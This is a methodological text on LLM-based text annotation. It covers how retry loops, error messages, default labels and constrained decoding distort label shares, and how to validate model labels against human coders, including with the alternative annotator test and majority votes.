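Suppose every retry is a new, independent draw. The pipeline accepts label $k$ on attempt $t$ if the first $t-1$ attempts fail and this one succeeds, which has probability $F^{t-1} p_k v_k$. Adding this up over all permitted attempts, and dividing by the probability that any attempt succeeds, gives the share of label $k$ among the accepted answers:

$$q_k = \frac{p_k v_k}{\sum_j p_j v_j}.$$

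Allowing more retries leaves fewer texts without a label, but it doesn't change each label's share, so the shares get no closer to those the model originally proposed.

As an example, suppose the model proposes "yes" 30% of the time on every speech. A "yes" passes with probability 0.60, because it needs a quotation that the program can find, and a "no" passes with probability 0.95. The share of "yes" among accepted answers is

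$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.60}{0.30 \times 0.60 + 0.70 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.180}{0.845} = 21.3\%.$$

Each attempt fails with probability 0.155, so only 0.155⁴, or 0.06%, of the speeches have no label after four attempts. The dataset looks complete, but it contains almost a third fewer "yes" labels than the model generated.

The result is very different if the model always proposes the same label for a given speech and only the rest of the answer varies. Suppose it always proposes "yes" for 30% of the speeches and "no" for the other 70%, with the same pass rates. A retry can then change the quotation but not the label. After four attempts, 2.6% (0.40⁴) of the "yes" speeches are still missing, but hardly any of the "no" speeches. The share of "yes" falls only to 29.5%, entirely because of the dropped cases.

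| Attempts allowed | New label each time: missing | New label each time: "yes" | Same label each time: missing | Same label each time: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 21.3% | 15.5% | 21.3% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 21.3% | 5.0% | 26.5% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 21.3% | 0.8% | 29.5% |

After a single attempt, stable labels look identical to labels that the model draws anew each time. Retrying gradually corrects the share when labels are stable. If the model draws a new label on each attempt, retrying replaces the missing values, which might have alerted the researcher to the distortion, with the same distorted mix of labels.

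Random sampling mostly changes the labels of borderline texts, so real collections contain both texts with stable labels and texts whose labels vary. Suppose the model always labels 20% of speeches "yes" and 60% "no", and is evenly split on the remaining 20%. It proposes "yes" 30% of the time overall. After four attempts, the share accepted as "yes" is 27.4%, and within the borderline group it falls from 50% to 38.7%.

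At temperature 0, a retry with an unchanged prompt will usually produce the same faulty answer. When it does, the outcome is the one in the first row of the table, however many attempts the pipeline allows.

Pass rates are likely to differ whenever one label requires more output than another. The validator used by Hellwig and colleagues checks every opinion in an answer. If each opinion independently has a 90% chance of passing, an answer with one opinion passes 90% of the time and an answer with five passes 59% of the time. Retries would then favour answers that list fewer opinions.

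Rejection and retry can also create a difference between groups. Suppose the model proposes "yes" for 30% of the speeches of each of two parties and draws a new label on each retry. A "no" passes the validator with probability 0.95 for both parties. A "yes" passes with probability 0.90 for one party, whose speeches come from clean transcripts, and 0.60 for the other, whose speeches come from poor scans. The accepted shares of "yes" are then 28.9% and 21.3%, and the validator causes the entire gap of 7.6 points.

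If the model invents quotations mainly for speeches that aren't populist, rejecting those answers removes false positives, and the 21.3% share after validation may be closer to the truth than 30%. The calculation shows how far the validator moves the estimate, but not whether it makes the estimate more accurate. To test that, people would need to label some of the texts whose first answers failed, without seeing the model's answers.

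### How an error message changes the next answer

The formula assumes that the probabilities stay the same on every attempt. They may change if the retry includes an error message, because the model then answers a different prompt. In Verma's loop, the new prompt also contains the rejected answer. Tichý and colleagues instead add only the validator's feedback to the original prompt.

Error messages can be good at correcting the format of answers. After the first message, 240 of Haiku 4.5's 475 answers passed on the second attempt, and by the third attempt the model no longer used fences. Verma never retried without a message, so the study can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of trying again.

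For annotation, it matters whether the message also changes the label. In the example with 30% "yes", the first attempt leaves 12% of the speeches with a rejected "yes" and 3.5% with a rejected "no". If the message leads the model to keep its label and fix the quotation, the final share of "yes" is still 30%. But if the message reads "a yes requires a quotation that appears in the speech", the model can satisfy it most easily by answering "no", which needs no quotation. If the model does this for every rejected "yes", the final share is 18%.

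Both pipelines would label every speech, and only a record of the rejected answers would reveal the difference. Storing the first label and asking again only for the field that failed can prevent such switches. If the model still can't supply a valid quotation, a person can check the text.

### Missing answers and default labels

Hellwig and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts per sentence. If the tenth answer was also invalid, the pipeline recorded an empty list of opinions. This is a reasonable way to score a failure in their benchmark, because every sentence contains at least one opinion and the empty list counts as a miss. The validator also required at least one opinion, so an empty list was recorded only when all ten attempts had failed.

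The same default would make the data ambiguous in a new collection where some sentences contain no opinion. A researcher would then allow the model to return an empty list, so an empty list could mean either that the model found no opinions or that it failed ten times. The failures would probably be most common in long sentences with several opinions, where an empty list omits the most.

Defaults can also influence a majority vote. In one of their methods, Hellwig and colleagues ran each prompt five times and kept an opinion if it appeared in at least three runs. A run that ended in the default counts as a vote against every opinion. If two of the five runs fail, an opinion has to appear in all three of the others to be kept.

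Recording failures as missing is more honest, but dropping those texts is safe only if they resemble the rest. Failures can also be uneven across models and tasks. Baumann and colleagues report that most models gave almost no unusable answers on most tasks, but Gemma 3 1B gave no usable label for 34.4% of the texts in a fake-news task, and Llama 3.2 3B gave none for 10.2% in a task on explicit hate speech.

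Larger models do not always fail less often. Gemma 3 27B failed on 7.0% and 7.6% of the texts in two politeness tasks, where several much smaller models had no failures. *Beyond Consensus* (2025), which had 14 models judge the output of other models, reports that validation failures left 9.7% of about 193,000 outputs without a label. The larger models in that study generally had fewer missing labels.

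Researchers can calculate how much missing labels could affect a result. If 7% of the texts have no label and the model labelled 20% of the rest "yes", the model's share of "yes" labels for the full collection is between 18.6% (if every unlabelled text is a "no") and 25.6% (if every one is a "yes"). If this range is too wide for the study's purpose, people can label the remaining texts, which are usually few enough to make this practical.

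### Preventing invalid answers with constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents invalid output instead of rejecting it afterwards. Before the model picks each token, the software masks every token that would break the required format, setting its probability to zero, and scales up the probabilities of the rest. This can guarantee valid JSON and a label from the list, but it can't enforce every rule, so a pipeline may still need a validator. Verma notes, for example, that the schemas constrained decoding tools accept often can't express checks across fields.

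Masking can change the labels because the software works one token at a time, without accounting for how the answer would have continued. Suppose the permitted labels are "populist" and "not populist". Without masking, the model would start with "populist" 40% of the time and "not" 60% of the time. Half of the answers starting with "not" would continue with "populist" and half with "sure".

| Answer | No constraint | Reject and retry | Masking |
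|---|---|---|---|
| populist | 40% | 57% | 40% |
| not populist | 30% | 43% | 60% |
| not sure | 30% | – | – |

Rejecting "not sure" and drawing again keeps the original ratio of 4 to 3 between the valid labels. Masking turns every "not sure" into "not populist", because the model has already written "not" when the software blocks "sure".

*AdapTrack* (2025) gives the general formula. Let $Z_i(s)$ be the probability that the model assigns to all permitted tokens at step $i$ of answer $s$. For two valid answers,

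$$\frac{P_{\text{masked}}(s)}{P_{\text{masked}}(s')} = \frac{P(s)}{P(s')} \times \frac{\prod_i Z_i(s')}{\prod_i Z_i(s)}.$$

In the example, $Z$ is 1 at every step in generating "populist" but falls to 0.5 at the second word of "not populist". The ratio is therefore (0.4 / 0.3) × 0.5, or 2 to 3.

The distortion can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that permits 17 strings of zeros and ones, only one of which starts with a zero. A model with no preference should produce each string with probability 1/17, but masking gives the string that starts with a zero a probability of 1/2.

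*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) adds that the effect is greatest when the model would rarely produce the required format on its own, for example when it would normally answer in a sentence but has to begin with a curly bracket.

These calculations show what can happen, but the effect on actual annotation depends on how often a model would otherwise write something the schema forbids. The best direct evidence comes from Cook and Song, who tested eleven open models on five classification datasets with 3 to 151 labels, using greedy decoding to avoid random sampling. For each text, they checked whether the label was correct with and without constraints. The table gives results for film-review sentences labelled on a five-step scale, as percentages of all sentences.

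| Model | Plain label: became correct | Plain label: became wrong | JSON: became correct | JSON: became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1.49 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.05 | 0.00 | 3.26 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 7.47 | 8.91 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.05 | 0.00 | 3.98 | 6.56 |

When models returned only the label, constraints made almost no difference for the eight with about 4 billion parameters or more. At most 0.62% of their answers on any dataset changed between correct and wrong. Very small models were less stable. On bank customers' questions, constraints changed 11.6% of Llama 3.2 1B's answers from correct to wrong and only 1.7% from wrong to correct.

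The JSON results are more worrying for reproducibility. Constraints lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 14B on film reviews by only 1.4 points but changed at least 16.4% of the labels. This is a minimum because the table doesn't count changes from one wrong label to another. The labels probably changed because the model chose them after slightly different text. With constraints, the software supplied the opening characters of the JSON, while the unconstrained model could begin differently, for example with a code fence.

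Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that most of the harm reported in earlier work came from changes to the prompt or the answer format, and that masking does no damage when both stay the same. In their tests, mostly on mathematics and letter puzzles, constrained output matched or beat unconstrained output under these conditions. Some gains were large. For example, Gemma 2 9B produced acceptable JSON for only 0.2% of school mathematics problems without constraints, and its accuracy rose from 0% to 86.7% with them.

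They also ran a small test on film reviews with four models. Restricting the output to "Positive" or "Negative" changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, which fits Cook and Song's results for plain labels. When the software allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad", but the prompt still specified the original labels, accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking can't lower the probability of the correct answer if the schema permits that answer. The populism example is consistent with this, because if the speech is populist, the correct label keeps its 40% while the wrong label rises from 30% to 60%. The proof therefore doesn't show that masking preserves the balance between the labels, which determines prevalence.

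Constrained decoding of a short label looks safe for annotation with a recent model, provided the list of allowed labels includes an option such as "unclear" if the codebook allows one. It is also better than a long series of retries when most failures are formatting errors. Single-letter labels would avoid the problem of labels that share a first word, but they lowered average accuracy by 3 to 6 points in Cook and Song's tests. For a longer JSON answer, it makes sense to label a few hundred texts with and without constrained decoding, count the labels that change, and then use one setting for the whole collection.

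### What to log

A final label and a note that the run succeeded are not enough to reconstruct any of these effects. Besides the model name and settings, the log should contain for every attempt:

- the identifier of the text and the number of the attempt
- the complete raw answer, before any repair
- the label in the answer, even if the validator rejected it
- every rule that the answer broke, including those that only become visible after the program removes a code fence
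- the exact retry message and any restricted list of options
- the reason the model stopped writing
- the source of the final label: first attempt, repair, mapping, retry, default or human decision

Recording why the model stopped helps to distinguish a bad answer from one that was cut off. One of Verma's attempts used its full allowance of 4,096 tokens and returned nothing. The log had no stop reason, so Verma could only infer that the model had reached the token limit. Connection errors need a separate category because they are unrelated to the content of the text.

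Researchers should also save the validator's code and software version. Verma did not record the version used during data collection, but kept all 4,396 answers from the full set of runs. Running them through a documented version later gave the same decision as the original for each answer.

With these records, a researcher can calculate the first-attempt validity rate for each label and for each group in the study. A table of first labels against final labels shows whether retries mostly repaired answers or replaced "yes" with "no". The researcher can also recalculate the main estimate from the first readable label of every text, including labels the validator rejected. In the example where each attempt produces a new label, this would give 30% instead of 21.3%, and the researcher would know to have people check the texts that account for the difference.

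## Checking model labels against human labels

Reading the texts that caused trouble, such as those whose first answers a validator rejected, can uncover errors but cannot show how common errors are in the whole collection. To find that out, people need to label a random sample of texts, and the researcher then compares their labels with the model's. The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw texts at random from the collection that the study will analyse.
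2. Divide them into a development set, for improving the prompt and choosing a model, and a test set.
3. Finish all the tuning on the development set and freeze the pipeline.
4. Have two or three people label every test text independently, with the final codebook and without seeing the model's output.
5. Run the whole pipeline on the test texts, including the validator, retries and any majority vote.
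6. Report how the labels compare for each category and each subgroup in the study, how many texts ended up without a label, and how often the people agreed with one another.

*Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) recommends this separation of tuning and testing. It also cautions that good results in earlier studies may not carry over to new datasets, because most of those studies covered only a few tasks.

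Dividing the texts at random does not always make the two sets independent. If both sets contain speeches from the same parliamentary debate, a rule that fixes an error in one speech will probably fix it in the others too, and the test result will be too good. Assigning each debate entirely to one set avoids this.

### How many texts to label

Suppose the model's label matches the human label on 180 of 200 test texts. Its accuracy in this sample is 90%, but another 200 texts would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval expresses this uncertainty:

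$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of texts, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Matching labels | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many texts. The formula also assumes that the texts are independent, and 200 sentences from ten speeches usually contain less information than 200 sentences from 200 speeches.

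Two hundred texts may be enough for overall accuracy, but not for a rare category. Suppose people find only 10 populist speeches among the 200:

| | Model: yes | Model: no |
|---|---|---|
| People: yes | 8 | 2 |
| People: no | 18 | 172 |

The model labels 180 speeches correctly, while a program that always answered "no" would label 190 correctly. Only 8 of the 26 speeches that the model calls populist are populist, so its precision is 31%, and its labels give a prevalence of 13% instead of 5%. Its recall is 8 out of 10, with an interval from 49% to 94%. To narrow that interval to 71% to 87%, the sample would need 100 populist speeches, which means labelling about 2,000 speeches drawn at random.

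Sampling by the model's label reduces some of this work. Suppose the model has labelled 10,000 speeches for populism, 1,300 of them "yes" and 8,700 "no", and people check 200 from each group. They find 62 populist speeches in the "yes" sample and 2 in the "no" sample. Precision is 31%, with an interval of 25% to 38%. Scaled up to the full groups, these rates suggest that the model found about 403 populist speeches and missed about 87, for a recall of 82%. But finding 2 missed speeches in a sample of 200 is compatible with anywhere from 24 to 311 missed speeches in the full collection, so recall could be between 56% and 94%. A researcher who cares about missed cases should use most of the extra labels on the "no" group. Texts in that group that a second model labelled "yes" are a good place to look, as long as the researcher records each text's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

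Errors can also be uneven when the category is not especially rare. In the conference talk *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, Bisbee and Spirling (2025) re-examined social media posts that people had labelled as offensive or inoffensive. About 28% were offensive. Three versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mislabelled 20% to 23% of all the posts. They mislabelled about 15% of the inoffensive posts, but missed 34% to 42% of the offensive ones. Someone studying offensive posts needs to know how many the models missed, which the overall error rate doesn't show.

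Comparing accuracy between subgroups raises the same difficulty. If the 200 test speeches come equally from two parties, the 180 correct labels could be 94 for one party and 86 for the other. That difference of 8 percentage points could distort a comparison between the parties, but its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 16 points. A test set of this size therefore can't rule out a large difference in accuracy between the parties, even if the measured accuracies are equal.

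### Hiding the model's label from the coders

Coders who are shown the model's label and asked whether it is right may drift towards that label, an effect called anchoring. Agreement then rises even though the model is no more accurate. Researchers may still use this method because it is faster than having coders label from scratch.

Verma twice checked a classifier that used fixed rules, not a language model, to sort rejected outputs by the kind of failure, such as a text that was too long. In the first check, the labelling screen displayed the classifier's category, and Verma agreed with it for 140 of 144 failures (97.2%). In the second, the category was hidden, and Verma chose the same category as the classifier for 69 of 100 failures (69.0%, with a 95% interval of 59% to 77%).

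Anchoring is not the only possible cause of the 28-point gap, because the two checks also differed in other ways. Verma consulted an AI assistant in the first check but not in the second. The first sample included rare kinds of failure, while the second covered only the three categories that still had unused cases. Labelling the first sample also exposed a defect in the classifier, and the 97.2% comes from comparing those labels with the corrected version. One person, who had also written the classifier, did all the labelling.

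Verma compared the 31 blind disagreements with the stored error records and found that the classifier had followed its rules in every case. In 18 of them, the validator had reported that a text was over its length limit, which Verma couldn't confirm by reading the output. Another 7 involved identifiers that didn't match a pattern. In the other 6, the output was inside a code fence, and Verma had either labelled the problem inside the fence or marked the case as ambiguous.

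The 69% therefore understates how well the classifier followed its rules, but the 97.2% is no better as evidence. A person who can't tell by eye whether a text has 240 or 260 characters doesn't verify a length label by agreeing with it. People were unsuited to checking that category, which became apparent only in the blind check.

A cleaner experiment would show coders the model's label for a random half of the texts and compare agreement in the two halves. For an ordinary test set, coders should not see the model's label, explanation or confidence score. They also shouldn't ask a chatbot for help, since its errors may resemble those of the model under test.

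The way researchers settle disagreements between the model and human coders can also inflate reported accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 20 of 200 texts, and an expert who reviews only those 20 sides with the model on 12. Reported accuracy rises from 90% to 96%. The review could not have lowered it, because the expert did not check the 180 texts where the model and the coders agreed. The correction is fairer if the expert also reviews a random sample of those texts and does not know which labels came from the model.

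### Errors in the human labels

Accuracy against human labels is a measure of agreement, and errors on either side lower it. Suppose a yes/no label from a person is right 90% of the time, the model is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. They match when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.86$$

When checked against the labels of one person who is right 90% of the time, the model appears to be 86% accurate, and even a perfect model would score only 90%. The majority label of three such people is right 97.2% of the time, which raises the model's measured accuracy to 92.5%. This is one reason to have three people label each test text. However, if the model and the people tend to make the same mistakes, the model's measured accuracy can exceed its true accuracy.

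The human error rate is usually unknown, so researchers look at how often people agree with one another. Nakamura and colleagues made this comparison for their 14 political science studies. Thirteen came from three leading journals. The researchers added one on climate change as a security threat because they expected the concept to be difficult for models. For each study, they drew 100 texts at random and turned the task into a yes/no question. The 13 language models and the three researchers, all PhD students, answered it. The students and the models used the same codebooks, and the students did not discuss hard cases.

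Human agreement varied widely. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning and 0.75 for taxes, but 0.22 for the enforcement of smoking bans and −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, where the students agreed no more often than expected by chance. Nakamura and colleagues used alpha to split the studies into two groups of seven.

| | Studies with higher human agreement | Studies with lower human agreement |
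|---|---|---|
| Alpha between people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between a model and people, all models except Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models match one student when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Models match one student when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Chance that two models disagree when the students are unanimous | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Chance that two models disagree when the students are split | 25.0% | 23.9% |

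Twelve of the 13 models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, and slightly more often in the harder studies. The exception was Mistral 7B, the oldest model.

The middle two rows are weaker evidence than they look. When two students disagree about a text, the third student's label is hard for anyone to predict, so the models' agreement with that student would fall even if the models were always right. The last two rows are more informative because disagreement among models is calculated without human labels. It was about three times as common on the texts the students disagreed about, which suggests that many of the disagreements come from the texts or the codebook.

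If unclear rules cause disagreement, clearer ones should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues wrote a clearer codebook for one of the studies, on whether texts concern an adversary's domestic politics. It added explicit conditions for inclusion and exclusion and guidance on mixed cases. With the new codebook, alpha among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and alpha between the students and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. But the students had written the new rules themselves and relabelled the same texts, so a shared understanding or memory may explain part of the gain. More consistent human labels would also raise a model's agreement with them even if the model's labels stayed the same.

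The study also recruited 165 online crowd workers in the United States. Each labelled 20 texts from one study, half from those on which the models agreed most and half from those on which they agreed least. The workers disagreed more on texts where the models or the students also disagreed. They agreed with the students less often than the models did, so cheap crowd labels are a poor standard for judging a recent model.

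Nakamura and colleagues conclude that there is little reason to prefer attentive human coders to models on quality alone. Their evidence supports this for coders who receive only a codebook. Ordinary coding teams also train, pilot the codebook and discuss difficult cases, and the researchers acknowledge that their figures probably understate what such a team would achieve. If trained coders reach an alpha of 0.8, a model that agrees with them only as well as the students in this study agreed with one another is clearly worse than a trained coder.

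Another limitation is that Nakamura and colleagues reconstructed the codebooks from the published articles with help from GPT-5.5, and wording drafted by a model might suit other models. But they report the same main findings for three papers with original, more detailed codebooks. The sample of 100 texts per study is also small for a rare label. In four of the studies, under 14% of the labels were "yes", and alpha was below 0.45 although the students gave the same label more than 85% of the time. With so few "yes" labels, changing a single one can move alpha considerably. The pattern across all 14 studies is therefore more reliable than the result for any one of them.

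### Equal agreement with unequal errors

Even if a model agrees with human labellers as often as they agree with one another, its labels can lead to a different answer to the research question, because the model's errors may all be in the same direction while the humans' errors cancel out.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 speeches are truly populist. Each human coder misses 40 of them and wrongly marks 40 others, so every coder arrives at the correct prevalence of 20%. The model finds all 200 but also marks 80 that are not populist, for a prevalence of 28%. If everyone's errors are independent, the comparison looks like this:

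| | Raw agreement | Kappa | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 86.0% | 0.56 | 20% and 20% |
| The model and a person | 84.8% | 0.59 | 28% and 20% |

The model agrees with human labellers more than they agree with one another, as measured by Cohen's kappa, but it overstates populism by two-fifths. A table comparing the model's labels with the human labels would reveal this problem by showing that false positives far outnumber false negatives. Studies should therefore include the full table of counts alongside any agreement measure they report.

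### The alternative annotator test

Researchers often want a yes/no answer on whether a model can replace human labellers, and an accuracy of 86% or a kappa of 0.59 doesn't give one. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test that gives this answer in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 texts, and it checks whether the model represents the group about as well as a member of the group does.

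1. Leave out one person.
2. For each text, compute the share of the remaining people whose label matches the model's, and the share whose label matches the left-out person's.
3. Compute $\rho^f$, the share of texts on which the model does at least as well as the person, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a margin that favours the model because it is cheaper.
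5. Repeat this for every person and correct the p-values for multiple testing with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins.
6. Count the people the model has beaten. It passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more.

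The choice of margin can change the result. Suppose one of three coders is left out, and on 100 texts this coder matches the other two better than the model does 12 times, the model matches them better 10 times, and the coder and the model tie 78 times. Then $\rho^h$ is 0.90 and $\rho^f$ is 0.88. The difference is 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.047. At a margin of 0.1, used for crowd workers, the test statistic is (0.02 − 0.1) / 0.047 = −1.7 and the p-value is about 0.046, which is too high after the correction for three tests. At a margin of 0.2, used for experts, the p-value is about 0.0001, and the model wins.

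A margin based on cost makes sense for deciding how to spend a budget, but it is an odd way to judge a dataset because it makes the most expensive annotators the easiest to replace. Readers need to know which margin a study used before they can decide how much weight to give a pass.

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. The outcome also depended on the question asked about the same material. For images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape.

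Passing is weak evidence of absolute quality. In one dataset, crowd workers sorted the relation between two words into 16 types, and pairs of workers agreed only 33% of the time. GPT-4o passed although it matched the majority label on only 38% of the word pairs. In another dataset, experts compared conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time but didn't beat any of the three experts, even with the more generous margin.

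Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could exploit this by comparing the model with weak annotators. They ask researchers to describe the annotators and their training, explain the choice of margin, and report how much the annotators agree with each other. When that agreement is low, they recommend a margin below 0.1 and more texts.

The test can also miss errors that all go one way. The model that found 28% of speeches populist instead of 20% would usually pass with three coders and 200 texts, even at a margin of 0.1. It produces more false positives than the coders but misses fewer populist speeches, so its expected disadvantage against each coder is only about 0.01. More fundamentally, a model gets the best possible score by always predicting the majority vote of these coders, including any mistakes they share.

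### A version for changing groups of annotators

The original test requires the same people to label every text, but crowd workers often label only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to such data. It repeatedly resamples the texts, draws at least three human labels for each, and replaces one with the model's. The model passes if the labels in these mixed sets agree with each other nearly as well as those in the all-human sets.

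With the default settings and panels of three, "nearly" means disagreement may grow by at most a tenth. If alpha among people is 0.60, the disagreement is 0.40, so alpha in the mixed panels may fall by at most 0.04. This kind of resampling, called the bootstrap, must show with 95% confidence that the drop is smaller than that. About 100 texts are often enough.

The test covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best of five prompting techniques for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%). The second figure is more favourable to the models because the prompts were chosen using the test data.

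Fewer than half of the tests published in November 2026 were passed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that recent models are generally interchangeable with people. This doesn't contradict the results from the 14 political science studies, which compare average levels of agreement, whereas passing this test requires statistical proof, for each dataset, that the loss is small. The tasks also differ, and success depended mainly on the task.

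Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that the labels contain too little shared signal for the model to preserve. They also note that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, such as one demographic group, and suggest testing each group separately when its perspective matters. The test also differs from real use in that each mixed panel contains two human labels for every model label, whereas the final dataset may contain no human labels.

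### Choosing the reference labels

People differ in how well they label, so a model's measured accuracy depends on who supplies the reference labels. Bermejo, Gago and colleagues (2025) had experts label Spanish news articles about local government finances through careful deliberation. Language models matched these labels better than outsourced human coders did. If the outsourced coders had supplied the reference labels, some of their mistakes would have been counted as model errors.

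Expert annotators still need clear guidelines. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, found that models did not remove the difficulties of manual annotation. Its guidelines did not specify whether annotators should mark implicit evaluations as well as explicit ones. The study keeps a high-quality human benchmark as the standard, while *AI and Research Methods* (2026) argues that such benchmarks become less secure as models match or exceed people on some tasks. On either view, researchers need to show that their reference labels are good enough to judge other labels against.

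Researchers should keep disagreement among the coders visible, which they can do by publishing every coder's label and reporting the model's accuracy separately for texts on which the coders agreed unanimously and texts on which they were divided. Errors on the first group are stronger evidence against the model, because the majority label in the second may be only one defensible reading. Nakamura and colleagues propose bounds for the final estimate that leave such cases open. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target*, a study of model-labelled advertisements, treats both human and model labels as noisy measurements. It cautions that when human raters are unreliable, standard validation figures are a poor guide to whether the human or model labels are closer to the concept being measured.

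For some tasks, a public record can replace the coders' judgement. In one of their case studies, Bisbee and Spirling compared the parties that models guessed from politicians' tweets with the politicians' actual parties. But few concepts in social science have such a record.

Bisbee and Spirling insist on a "gold standard" sample for checking the model that labels the full collection, but accept that either people or the most advanced language model available could label that sample. In the second case, a cheaper or open model would label everything, and the leading model would label only the sample. The title of their 2026 working paper, *What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard*, suggests that human labels have already lost that status. Nakamura and colleagues cite the paper among work that questions whether human labels should be assumed to be free of error.

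Using a leading model as the reference is reasonable if there is separate evidence that it labels the concept better than the available people do. Without that evidence, another model's agreement with it is hard to interpret. Suppose a cheap model is right on 80% of yes/no labels and the leading model on 88%. If they are never wrong on the same text, they agree on 68% of the texts. If the cheap model repeats every mistake of the leading one, they agree on 92%. The cheap model's accuracy is 80% in both cases, so a researcher who has only the agreement rate can't tell whether it understates or overstates that accuracy.

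## How much can be known without human labels

Researchers without human labels usually rely on one of four substitutes: agreement between repeated runs, agreement between models, the model's stated confidence, or review by a second model. These substitutes can expose errors but cannot show that few remain.

Suppose every text has one correct label, and two sets of labels differ on 12% of the texts. At least one set is wrong on each of those texts, so the average error rate of the two sets is at least 6%. There is no matching upper limit, because both sets could be wrong on every text where they agree.

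### Agreement between repeated runs

*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) is a typical example of relying on repetition. GPT-4 and GPT-4o labelled texts five times for 11 biased patterns of thought, which is a subjective task. Fleiss' kappa between the runs was moderate to substantial. This is evidence only that the labels are stable, although the paper treats it as evidence that repeated runs can find reliable labels.

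The linguistic annotation tests by Tichý and colleagues show how much the stability of labels can differ from their accuracy. At temperatures up to 1, the open model GLM-5.1 had a kappa of 0.89 to 0.92 between runs and an accuracy of 86% to 88%. With so much agreement, most of the mislabelled items must have been wrong in both runs. At a temperature of 1.5, kappa fell to 0.74, but label quality declined only modestly.

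In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured the relationship between agreement and correctness on much harder material. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course put science and mathematics questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 times each. The share of answers that matched the most common answer correlated at only 0.20 to 0.59 with whether that answer was right. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

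The 48% figure doesn't apply to ordinary annotation, because the questions were graduate-level and the models date from April 2025. But the correlation was positive for every model and prompt tested, which supports using repeated runs to decide which texts to read first, though not reporting agreement between runs as accuracy.

### What a majority vote assumes

Taking the majority label from several models can correct one model's error when most of the others label the text correctly. The benefit depends on whether the models make their errors independently. If three models each label 85% of texts correctly and their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.85³, or 61.4%, of the texts, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.85² × 0.15, or 32.5%. The majority is therefore right on 93.9% of the texts. If all three models make the same errors, the majority is right on only 85%.

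Real models fall between these extremes. In one simple case, the three models behave like a single model on a share $\rho$ of the texts and err independently on the rest. The correlation between any two models' errors is then $\rho$, and the majority's accuracy is

$$M = \rho\,p + (1-\rho)(3p^2 - 2p^3),$$

where $p$ is the accuracy of each model. In another case, every text has its own difficulty, and the models err independently once that difficulty is fixed. The last column of the table assumes that difficulty follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1.

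| Correlation between errors | One shared answer on some texts | Texts differ in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| 0.25 | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| 0.50 | 89.5% | 86.5% |
| 0.75 | 87.2% | 85.3% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 85.0% |

The columns differ because a correlation describes pairs of models and does not determine how often all three are right together. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of stock predictions by three models, makes this point with an extreme example. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, and the majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if the errors had been independent.

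Shared errors also weaken the common rule of accepting a label when every model agrees. Suppose three models each label yes/no questions with 85% accuracy. If their errors are independent, they would be wrong on 0.5% of the texts on which they agree. If they share all their errors, they would agree on every text and be wrong on 15%.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, provided the first large measurement of how often models make the same errors. Among 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. More accurate models shared more of their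 errors, even when they came from different companies. These percentages aren't error correlations, and they aren't useful for yes/no labels, because two wrong answers to a yes/no question are always the same.

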